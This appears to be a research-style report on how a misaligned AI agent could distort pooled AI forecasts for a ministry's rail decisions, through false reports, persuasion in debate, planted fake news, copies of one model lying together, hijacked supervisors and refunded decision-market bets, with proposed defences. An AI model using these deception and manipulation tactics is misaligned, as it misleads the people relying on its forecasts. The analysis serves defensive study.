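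The manipulator should sometimes be a more capable model than the other traders. In Galanis's markets, a trader's profit rose by about £14 for each additional point it scored on an index of AI capability and fell by about £11 for each additional point in its team's average score. A strong manipulator in a weak pool might therefore cover its losses on false trades with profits from the other traders' mistakes.

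To find out whether the other agents believe a false price, the researchers could ask them for sealed forecasts before and after they see it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) already uses sealed forecasts to stop AI agents from copying one another. If the forecasts stay accurate but the price does not recover, the agents lack money or a good enough reason to trade. If the forecasts move with the price, the manipulator has persuaded the agents. Trading would also have to continue after the manipulator stopped, so that the researchers could measure any recovery in the price.

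Such an experiment would be feasible. If final prices have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing about 565 markets with a manipulator and 565 without one would give an 80% chance of detecting an average distortion of five points. That is fewer markets in total than Galanis ran in January. Testing every combination of conditions would take more markets, but running each set of clues both with and without a manipulator would reduce the number needed.

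Varying what the nine honest agents know about the tenth would be most useful to the ministry. They might know nothing, know that one of the traders could be a manipulator, or know that the tenth agent's owner sells trains. If the price recovers only in the last case, disclosing owners' interests to the other traders would protect the market better than adding more traders.

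## One misleading voice in a discussion among AI forecasters

In a market, a trader influences other agents mainly through the price. Even when agents in Galanis's markets misstated facts in their comments, the comments had no clear effect on accuracy. But in a discussion, forecasters read one another's reasons before giving a final answer, so a persuasive participant can change the others' forecasts as well as its own.

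### What persuasion adds to a false report

Suppose the ministry asks its ten systems about a second rail line, and all ten privately believe it has a 10% chance of opening on time. If the misaligned agent reports 90%, the mean rises from 10% to 18%. If it also persuades three others to report 90%, the mean rises to 42%, and the ministry orders trains for this line too.

| Other forecasters persuaded to report 90% | Mean | Median |
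|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% |
| Three | 42% | 10% |
| Four | 50% | 50% |
| Five | 58% | 90% |

As before, the median stays at 10% until half the pool reports 90%. But it doesn't protect against an argument that moves everyone a little. If all nine honest forecasters go from 10% to 20%, the median also rises to 20%.

Paying for accuracy deters false arguments even less than it deters false reports. The agent can argue for 90% in the discussion and then submit 10%. If it has persuaded three others, the mean is still 34%, but the agent expects no penalty because the ministry scores the number it submits, not what it said. The three forecasters it misled become less accurate and may lose influence in later pools.

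On the other hand, discussion gives honest forecasters a chance to expose a bad argument, which they can't do when a formula combines their numbers. Experiments show both effects, and which one is stronger depends heavily on the models.

### A discussion in which nobody lied

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared voting with discussion on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The models had to decide how each market should pay out, so they were judging past events rather than forecasting. Three models from different developers read the same news articles and answered yes or no. In one version, they answered independently, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence decided the result. In the other, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could revise its answer before a majority vote.

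The weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The discussion version was right only 76.1% of the time, below even the worst single model, at 81.2%. Kota attributes the fall to confidently wrong models that talked others out of correct answers. No model had instructions to mislead, so if this explanation is right, persuasion can make a pool less accurate even without a manipulator.

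But by the study's own counts, persuasion can't explain most of the fall. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers after reading one another. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. The final answers imply that each model in the discussion version was right only about 75% or 76% of the time before reading the others. The two versions used differently worded prompts for the first answer, which may be why the discussion version started out worse.

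The study is more useful as evidence about agreement. When all three models independently gave the same answer, they were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split two to one. Agreement reached through discussion was much less informative. The models were right on 56.9% of the 58 questions where they disagreed at first and then converged, while the majority was right on 52.7% of the 129 where they never converged. Chance could easily explain that difference.

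In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra (2026) found a similar problem with three other models on questions about knowledge, values and safety. Debate made the groups slightly more accurate than a vote on their first answers. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when each model reconsidered alone. An operator who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability should therefore check for it before the discussion starts.

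Kota suggests accepting unanimous, confident answers automatically and sending the rest to a person. This rule would stop one liar among three from getting a false answer accepted when the other two disagree. But the liar could send every question to human review by dissenting, which would help a manipulator who wants to delay a decision.

### Deliberate adversaries in older models

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, made one of three debating agents an adversary. They gave it a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and told it to convince the other two. After three rounds, the accuracy of the majority answer was 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates without an adversary.

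Some of this loss would have happened without any persuasion, because the adversary also had a vote. If three honest agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer instead, the majority is right only when the other two both are, which is 49% of the time.

The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion. Groups of GPT-3.5 models lost 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the subject. Groups of GPT-4o models did anything from losing 6 points to gaining 9, and they agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. So even in 2024, a stronger model could largely resist a single adversary running on the same model.

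The obvious defences did little for the weaker models. Agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not recover in longer debates, and larger groups started with higher accuracy but still became less accurate from round to round. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped most models but not all. The adversary could easily strengthen its attack by writing several arguments and having another model pick the most convincing, which lowered accuracy by about seven more points on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

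Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied how a team's organisation affects the damage from a faulty agent. They made one agent faulty in teams of two to five that wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences or judged the quality of text. They did not tell the other agents about the fault.

| Structure | How agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
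|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss, and one above them decides | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues explain the result by the deciding agent's ability to compare several versions of the same answer. In a linear team, an agent receives only its predecessor's work. The study had two systems of each kind, and they differed in other ways too, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Adding an inspector to check messages and telling agents to challenge one another recovered up to 96% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems.

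### Current models are harder to mislead

The newest results are much more encouraging. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five debaters, with a sixth model that read their final answers and chose the group's answer. They gave each group 100 factual questions, corrupted one to three debaters, and counted how often the group got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without an attack.

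| Model in all six roles | Corrupted debaters | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 7.6% or 14.8%, depending on the instructions |
| GPT-4o | Two, pushing the same wrong answer | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | Three, pushing the same wrong answer | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | Three, each choosing its own wrong answer | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Three, pushing the same wrong answer | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Three, pushing the same wrong answer | 3.3% |

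With GPT-6 Astra, three colluding liars in a group of five did almost no measurable damage. Judging from the percentages, the group answered 61 questions correctly without an attack and got two of those wrong under attack, but some answers would change in a repeat run even without one. When the three corrupted GPT-4o agents had goals other than causing a wrong answer, between 1.9% and 3.8% of right answers still became wrong.

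At most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one. The colluders could still win by creating doubt, as they did on a question about the highest-grossing film. Both honest GPT-4o agents began with the right answer, *Avatar*, but after reading three reports supporting *Avengers: Endgame*, they described the evidence as inconclusive or ambiguous. The deciding model then followed the three colluders because they were the majority.

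Counting only switched answers understates this kind of influence on a forecast. If an argument moves an honest forecaster from 10% to 40%, its yes-or-no answer is still no, but its forecast has crossed the ministry's 35% threshold. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found the same two effects in groups whose members each saw only part of the evidence. A single deceptive agent led some members to a false conclusion and left others more uncertain. That agent held a key piece of evidence, which makes a liar more dangerous because the others can't check its account against their own documents.

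The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra also may not carry over to a pool of unequal models. Liu and colleagues used the same model for the liars and their targets, so both became more capable together. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), weaker models are poor at judging arguments, although agents that start in a correct majority nearly always end with the right answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could make groups less accurate even when strong models outnumbered weak ones and none was adversarial. The ministry should worry most about a misaligned agent that is much more capable than the other nine.

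A misleading agent is more dangerous if it has a good reputation. In Batra's tests, telling a model that an argument came from a source with a good track record swayed it more than citing the source's professional status. An agent that forecasts honestly on routine questions could therefore gain credibility in discussion as well as weight in a pooling formula. The ministry could reduce this effect by removing names and records from the arguments before the others read them. It would also have to stop participants from describing their own records, which they could exaggerate.

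### The supervisor as a check and a target

In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, ten agents research the question independently, and a supervising model reads their reasoning. The supervisor lists the points on which they disagree, searches for evidence on those points, and produces a revised forecast along with its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revised forecast if that confidence is high, and the mean of the ten forecasts otherwise.

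This procedure is more restrained than asking a model to read ten forecasts and write down a better one. Alur and colleagues compared several methods on the same set of questions:

| How the ten forecasts became one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches and overrides the mean only when confident | 0.1125 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Model asked to merge the forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Model asked to pick the best forecast | 0.1191 |

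The model that simply merged the forecasts did worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. This is especially harmful when an outlier is deliberately false. In the second rail line example, the mean gives the false forecast of 90% a tenth of the weight. A merging model that gave it 30% of the weight would produce a forecast of 34% instead of 18%.

The supervisor's advantage over the plain mean is small, and all ten forecasters in the test were honest. With a liar present, the supervisor could remove the distortion by finding evidence that the false report was wrong, or it could make the distortion much larger by believing the liar. Suppose it restores the forecast to 10% with probability a, adopts the liar's 90% with probability b, and otherwise leaves the mean at 18%. The average distortion is then

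0.08(1 − a − b) + 0.80b.

This is less than the 0.08 from the plain mean only if a is more than nine times b. A supervisor of ten forecasters must therefore catch more than nine lies for every one it accepts, or the ministry would do better on average without it.

Nobody seems to have measured that ratio for a forecasting supervisor, but there is evidence of both kinds of behaviour. In one *MADBench* debate, the deciding model rejected an answer that three of the five debaters supported, because it judged their sources to be fabricated. By contrast, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a model which consulted others before deciding became less accurate as more of them misled it. Its accuracy also fell further when the advisers were more capable or their arguments were longer.

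A model can notice a disagreement and still forecast without caution. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested several systems, including the AIA Forecaster, with fake news articles. When the models saw two conflicting fabrications, 83% of their written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about which way the evidence pointed.

An agent that can write to the supervisor can also partly control what the supervisor investigates. It might raise a plausible dispute about tunnel inspections to draw attention away from the missing signals. If the agent can take over the supervisor, the other forecasters no longer affect the result. When Liu and colleagues instructed a deciding model to ignore the debate and return a chosen wrong answer, it did so every time.

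The ministry could limit this risk by capping how far the supervisor may depart from the mean. With a cap of ten points, a supervisor that believed the liar could raise the forecast for the second line from 18% to 28% at most. If the supervisor caught the lie, it could still bring the forecast back to 10%.

### When discussion improves forecasts

An operator might avoid all these problems by banning discussion, but that would also give up some accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, then forecast again. The researchers used the median as the group's forecast and measured accuracy by the logarithmic score (log loss).

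| Group | Evidence | Log loss before discussion | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped only the mixed groups, perhaps because copies of one model tend to share the same errors. The evidence for this benefit is modest, because if discussion had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still give a p-value of 0.017 or lower about 7% of the time. The extra information the researchers supplied also did not improve the models' first forecasts, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups whose members have valuable facts to share.

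Other work also suggests that discussion helps. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed at first, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports four studies that favour discussion, including one in which 12 AI forecasters in groups of three predicted 44 events at the football World Cup. In another, three weak models monitoring a stronger one for sabotage caught more of it when they talked to each other than when they judged separately. Discussion can thus help honest agents expose a manipulator, at least if the manipulator is not part of the conversation.

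Discussion among different models reduced log loss by about 0.02 per question. In the rail example, suppose the misaligned agent persuades three others to move halfway to its false report, from 10% to 50%. The mean is then 30%, instead of the 18% that the false report would produce alone, which adds about 0.09 to the expected log loss. By this rough comparison, discussion would still improve the average score if the agent succeeded on fewer than about one question in five. But an agent that cares about only one train order does not need to succeed that often.

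The ministry can keep some of the benefit by collecting sealed forecasts before the discussion and limiting how far the discussion can move the result. In the example, the median of the sealed forecasts is 10%. If the final forecast may differ from it by at most five points, the misaligned agent can't get it above 15%, even by persuading everyone. If the discussion moves the forecast to the limit, a person could check the argument responsible before the ministry signs anything. But a forecaster with decisive new evidence would also have to wait for that check.

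## Shared evidence and shared models

Sealed forecasts protect a pool from a persuasive member, but not from a false belief that its members share. Suppose one of the ministry's ten forecasters publishes a false report that the rail line's signals are finished. The other nine, all honest, each find the report during their research and raise their forecasts from 30% to 50%. The forecaster that planted it submits its honest forecast of 30%. The mean is 48%, the median and the trimmed mean are both 50%, and the ministry orders the trains.

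Each honest forecast here contains a shared error of 20 points plus the forecaster's own errors. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. Medians and trimming limit how far a few unusual reports can move the result, so here they limit the effect of the accurate report, which is the only unusual one.

The manipulator may even gain influence if the line fails to open. Under the simple scheme for weighting forecasters by past accuracy, its share of the weight would rise from 10% to 13%, or to 21% if the report had raised the other forecasts to 70%. A market might not do better, because traders who believe the report have no reason to sell.

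### Fabricated news and small models

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how far planted news can move AI forecasters' predictions. They took 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench and built an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters could read only articles published before each forecast date. All three used small language models that anyone can download. Each searched the archive, kept the articles it rated most relevant, summarised them and took the median of five forecasts. The researchers then added false articles to their private copy of the archive.

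Among forecasts that started on the side of 50% that a false article argued against, one article moved 56% to the other side. Five articles moved 69–73%, and the most accurate forecaster's average Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37.

Some forecasts would have crossed 50% anyway. When the researchers ran one forecaster twice on the same questions, 12% of its forecasts crossed by chance. Extra reading can also change a forecast even if it favours neither side, so the researchers tried adding five neutral articles instead. These moved between 17% and 32% of eligible forecasts, depending on the forecaster and the direction. Subtracting that effect leaves 41 to 54 percentage points that the false content of five articles can explain. There is no such comparison for a single article, so the 56% figure probably overstates the effect of its content.

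The publisher named on a false article made almost no difference to the forecasts. The same false articles raised the average forecast by 21 or 22 points whether their labels named major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive. Restricting the archive to trusted publishers helps only if the operator verifies where each article came from instead of relying on the label.

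False articles moved a forecaster's predictions further when it was more selective about relevance. The version that kept at most five articles instead of ten was more accurate when nobody interfered. But the false articles addressed the question directly and scored highly for relevance, so they made up 3.7 of the five articles it kept, compared with 4.1 of ten for the less selective version.

A better defence is to make a separate forecast from each document, add one made without any documents, and take the median. With one false article, this cut the average shift from 13 points to 3. With five, the false articles supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts behind each median, and 52% of eligible forecasts still crossed 50% when the articles argued for yes. As in a pool of agents, the median limits the effect of false reports only while they are a minority, and one author can write several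 articles.

The three forecasters were weak. After reading genuine news, they had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.250, worse than the 0.127 they would have earned by always answering 15%, the share of events that happened. A more capable model might be harder to fool.

### Larger models also followed false articles

Newer evidence gives little support to that hope. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested five recent models from five companies, although several were smaller, faster models rather than their companies' strongest. A single false article among the five passages a model read reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it and 74% of the opposing forecasts on prediction-market questions. The false article changed more than half of all decisions, compared with about a fifth for a genuine article in the same position.

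A false article can affect a forecast only if the forecaster finds it. A simple system that searched once found it in 17% of its runs on stock questions. The researchers also rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, from their published descriptions. These run many searches and found the article about 90% of the time. The table shows how many opposing forecasts changed sides when each system did its own searching.

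| Type of question | One search, one forecast | AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | xAI system (rebuilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |

Many of the changes counted in the stock figures had nothing to do with the article, since about 20% of opposing forecasts changed sides even when the simple system did not find it, compared with only about 5% on the other questions. The thorough research that makes these systems accurate therefore also exposes them to planted evidence.

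Pooling forecasts gave little protection against the false article. A single-search forecaster that read the article changed its decision on 60% of stock questions. One agent inside the AIA Forecaster changed its decision on 39%, a lower rate largely because it read about 22 passages instead of five. Averaging ten such agents reduced the rate only to 34%. The supervisor noted the article's thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but it replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300.

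Asking a model whether an article is false is not enough either. Shown one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in a hundred were false, only about 2% of the flagged articles would actually be false. The models could detect some difference, since they picked out the false article 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated, but an operator would not normally know how many articles were false.

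The damage may also not show up in a forecaster's record. On stock questions, forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the false articles and 52% with them. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The invented stories were right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out. A manipulator who wants trains ordered whether or not the line will open would similarly push some forecasts toward the right answer and others away from it.

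The ministry's question, about 2028, looks further ahead than these, so its forecast might be harder to move. A single article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about stock prices a week ahead, but 54% of those a month ahead. However, a false claim about finished signals would stay relevant for longer than most company news.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond events too recent for a model to know about. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created fictional worlds with thousands of articles, in which several sources supported each correct answer. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model could have kept searching but rarely did, and it remained confident. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents writing long research reports, including Google's Gemini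 Deep Research, could also adopt conclusions from misleading documents. Checks before and after the research reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, two defences worked against a single false article. Reversals fell from 74% to 23% when a model filtered out passages it judged false, but the filter also removed a third of the genuine passages. Reversals fell from 82% to 14% when each of eight forecasting runs was given a different part of the archive and the system took the median forecast, but this made the system about a third less responsive to genuine news. Together, the defences withstood four false articles but not sixteen. Dividing the archive also requires control over it, which a system searching the open web doesn't have.

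### How many independent forecasters are there?

Forecasters can share errors even when nobody plants anything, because they learned from similar text or reason in similar ways. One can express the loss as an *effective number* of independent forecasters, m. Their average would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to s²(r + (1 − r)/n), the earlier formula for n forecasters whose errors have variance s² and correlation r, gives

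m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.66, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters would be worth 3.6.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Kota's three models decided how prediction markets should pay out, and their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product data for online shops.

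| Study | Forecasters or judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kota | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Spiro's correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. Suppose each of many events has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters report 30% give or take ten points, with unrelated mistakes. Their errors will still correlate at about 0.95, because both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

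All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points, which would be enough to move a 30% forecast past the ministry's threshold.

In the other studies, the models were judging questions that already had answers, so unpredictable outcomes can't explain their correlated errors. Kota's three models read the same articles, so missing or misleading evidence probably accounts for some of the errors they shared. Their majority was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would almost always have been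 right.

More complex formulas for combining judgments recover little of this loss. Kohli weighted the judges by accuracy and estimated each one's pattern of errors, but closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose the correct answer.

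### Choosing models that differ

An operator can reduce shared errors in a pool by choosing models for their differences as well as their accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model (2026)* proves that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors correlate, a less accurate model that makes different mistakes can improve the pooled forecast more than a more accurate one.

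In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested teams drawn from five AI models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models, with no more than three from any one model. The best team used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

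Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but excluding it lowered the best team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The study gives no confidence intervals and chose the best team on the same questions it used for scoring, so the size of Grok 4's advantage is uncertain.

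Douven's results are consistent with this. The weights his aggregation formula learned for 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of their errors and −0.08 with their individual accuracy. But adding models doesn't guarantee more diversity. When Peng and colleagues combined three weaker models instead of two, the combination matched the strongest model in only one more of their 16 groups, and that gain disappeared with four or five models.

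Diverse models become harder to find as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and other features. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so an operator who pooled them because their brands differed would have added almost no diversity.

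Rewarding members for disagreeing with one another also gives a manipulator an opening. When a pool averages its members' forecasts, its squared error equals their average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Disagreement therefore helps only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average error. Suppose ten forecasters all report 30% for an event that does not happen, so the pool's error is 0.090. If one of them reports 90% instead, the variance rises from zero to 0.032, but the average error rises to 0.162 and the pool's error to 0.130. Because a false report can add variance and still make the forecast worse, an operator should measure whether a member's differences have improved past forecasts, not just how much it disagrees.

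Even that test can't detect a member that lies only when trains are at stake. If its honest forecasts were unusually independent, that member may have more influence than its accuracy alone would justify. Some of these formulas also use negative weights, as Douven's did for nine models, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowers the pooled forecast. A manipulator that knew its weight was negative could raise the pooled forecast by reporting a low probability, which might look like caution.

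### One agent in many seats

Each false report so far has come from one member of the pool, but one agent may control several members. Suppose six of the ministry's ten forecasting services run on the same model, and that model has a preference for ordering the trains. All six may then answer 90%, which makes the mean of the ten forecasts 66% and the median 90%. The six copies don't need to communicate, because the same preference and reasoning can lead each of them to the same lie.

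The payment rule doesn't stop copies of an agent from misreporting together. In the original example, a report of 90% costs the liar an expected $36, and each point of distortion is worth $12. Six such reports cost $216 and raise the mean by 36 points, which is worth $432. If the ministry uses the median instead, the distortion is worth $720. Students who manipulated a laboratory market in groups of four could each hold back and let the others take the losses, but copies that care about the same total payoff have no reason to do that.

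The number of services is therefore a poor count of independent participants, because a single cause can change several reports at once. A preference that arose in training may appear in every copy of a model, while a secret instruction to one copy affects only that copy. An operator with six accounts can instruct all of them even if each uses a different model. Ten unrelated models with ten honest operators can all base their forecasts on the same false article.

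Computer scientists call the use of many identities by one participant a *Sybil attack*, a term that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance (2026)* traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur. An operator can't reliably detect such an attack from the forecasts alone, because identical reports may come from separate investigations and reports that look different may be reworded versions of a single observation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no rule based only on the reports can always distinguish independent evidence from repeated evidence.

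Software can easily create identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* cites security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. A group of accounts can also build a good reputation by reporting favourable dealings with one another.

### What identity checks can establish

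The most direct remedy is to find out who is behind each account. *Binding Agent ID (2025)* proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, so that each extra identity costs money and someone is responsible for it. This would discourage a hobbyist with a thousand accounts, but it would do less against a train manufacturer, which could set up six companies for a tiny fraction of the order's value.

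Some systems use biometric data or social connections to confirm that each account belongs to a different person, but these checks don't solve the problem for AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0 (2026)* points out that an AI agent has no body to identify and costs almost nothing to copy, and concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

Giving newcomers little weight helps only if there are few of them. *Deliberative Curation (2026)*, a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, limits what each new identity can do but acknowledges that thousands of them could still outweigh established members. For example, if each newcomer had a hundredth of an established member's weight, a thousand newcomers would match ten established members. The proposal therefore also calls for registration costs, limits on how quickly anyone can create identities, and monitoring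 for suspicious patterns.

The ministry has an easier task than an open market because it can choose its ten services and investigate their owners. But knowing who owns a service doesn't reveal which model it runs. A service may also change its model after joining, and the new model would then inherit the old model's record. *Who is the 'I' in AI? (2026)* lists such changes as a risk, along with one operator holding many valid identities.

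If the services disclose their models, the ministry can average the six forecasts that come from the same model, count the average as one forecast, and take the median of the resulting five. If the other four services report 30%, the median is 30% instead of 90%. This loses little accuracy, because six versions of one model add little independent information. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.53, six judges provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

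If a service won't say which model it uses, the ministry could compare the service's mistakes with those of known models. But unrelated models make many of the same mistakes, so similar errors are only weak evidence that the service uses a particular model. A contract that requires disclosure and allows audits would be more reliable, although a dishonest service could still route the ministry's questions to a different model.

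### Separating both models and evidence

Using different models does not protect a pooled forecast if they all read the same false article. *One Fabrication Is Enough* compared four models on prediction-market questions and found that they followed the article at almost the same rate, between 73% and 77%. Giving copies of one model different documents also leaves the pool exposed to any preference the copies share. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of forecasting teams report both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

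The ministry could use five models from different developers and give each a separate part of a news archive that the ministry controls. One false article would then reach only one forecaster, and a hidden preference in one model would affect only one forecast, so the median of the five would usually change little. The manipulator could still shift the median substantially by planting false articles in three parts of the archive, or by combining one compromised model with false articles in two other parts.

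The same arrangement would make the pool slow to respond to real news. If only one outlet reported that the signals had failed a safety test, one forecaster would lower its estimate and the median would barely change. The ministry could have an official read the documents behind any forecast that differs sharply from the rest. For a claim about unfinished signals, the official could ask for the test certificate, which would be better evidence than a sixth model's opinion of the article.

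## When decisions depend on the forecast

The ministry can check a forecast for one rail line against the line's opening date. But if it uses forecasts to choose between two options, it will never learn whether the forecast for the rejected one was right. An agent can lie about that option without being proved wrong, and the usual kind of market refunds its bets on it.

### Refunded bets

Suppose the ministry has to hire one of two signalling contractors, A and B, and wants the line to open on time. It sets up a *decision market*, a market used to forecast the result of each option before choosing one. One contract pays $1 if the ministry hires A and the line opens on time, and the other does the same for B. The ministry hires the contractor whose contract trades at the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

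The line's true chance of opening on time is 60% with A and 50% with B, and the prices start there. An agent that wants B to get the job buys No shares in A's market until the price falls to 45%. With b = 100 in the market maker's formula, this costs $28.8. The ministry hires B and returns the $28.8, so the agent loses only the use of its money for a while. If the bets had stood, it would have expected to lose about $4.5. The line's chance of opening on time is now ten percentage points lower than it would have been with A.

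The agent could also get B hired by pushing B's price above 60%, but then its bets would stand, and it would lose an expected $2.50 by pushing the price to 61%. Pushing down the price of the option it dislikes costs nothing, so an operator looking for manipulation should start with late sales of the losing option.

Refunds also weaken other traders' incentive to correct the price. A trader who knows that A's chance is 60% can buy Yes shares at 45 cents, but the purchase is refunded unless the ministry hires A. Raising A's price to match B's takes about $9.50, so a trader with $5 earns nothing unless others also buy. A trader with $32 can restore the price to 60% and expects to gain $4.50 from the manipulator. The manipulator therefore loses money only if the manipulation fails, and nobody can correct the price if the manipulator trades last.

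### Traders who don't care who wins

A trader may want the wrong decision even if it has no stake in either option. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager hiring a software developer. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. B's price is already correct, so the trader can earn money only by raising A's price to 70%, and only if the manager hires A. So it also pushes B's price below 70%. The misled manager hires A, and with b = 100 the trader expects to earn about $2.2.

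The same problem arises with a single adviser and no market. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed the problem in 2010. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the adviser's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If the adviser claims that the first action has only a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the decision-maker takes the second. The expected penalty is then 0.56, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

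Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. A rule could reward good outcomes directly, but the decision-maker would then have to put a value on every possible outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

### Choosing at random

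Chen and colleagues showed that the decision-maker can fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the payments by the chosen option's probability. Suppose the ministry hires the contractor with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Once the manipulator has pushed A's price below B's, A has a 5% chance of being hired. If the ministry does hire A, it multiplies all gains and losses on A by 20, so the manipulator expects to lose $90 instead of $4.50. Because this happens only 5% of the time, the manipulator's overall expected loss is $4.50, the same as if the bets had always stood. The probability and the multiplier cancel for any probability above zero, so a trader can't improve its expected trading profit by changing the decision.

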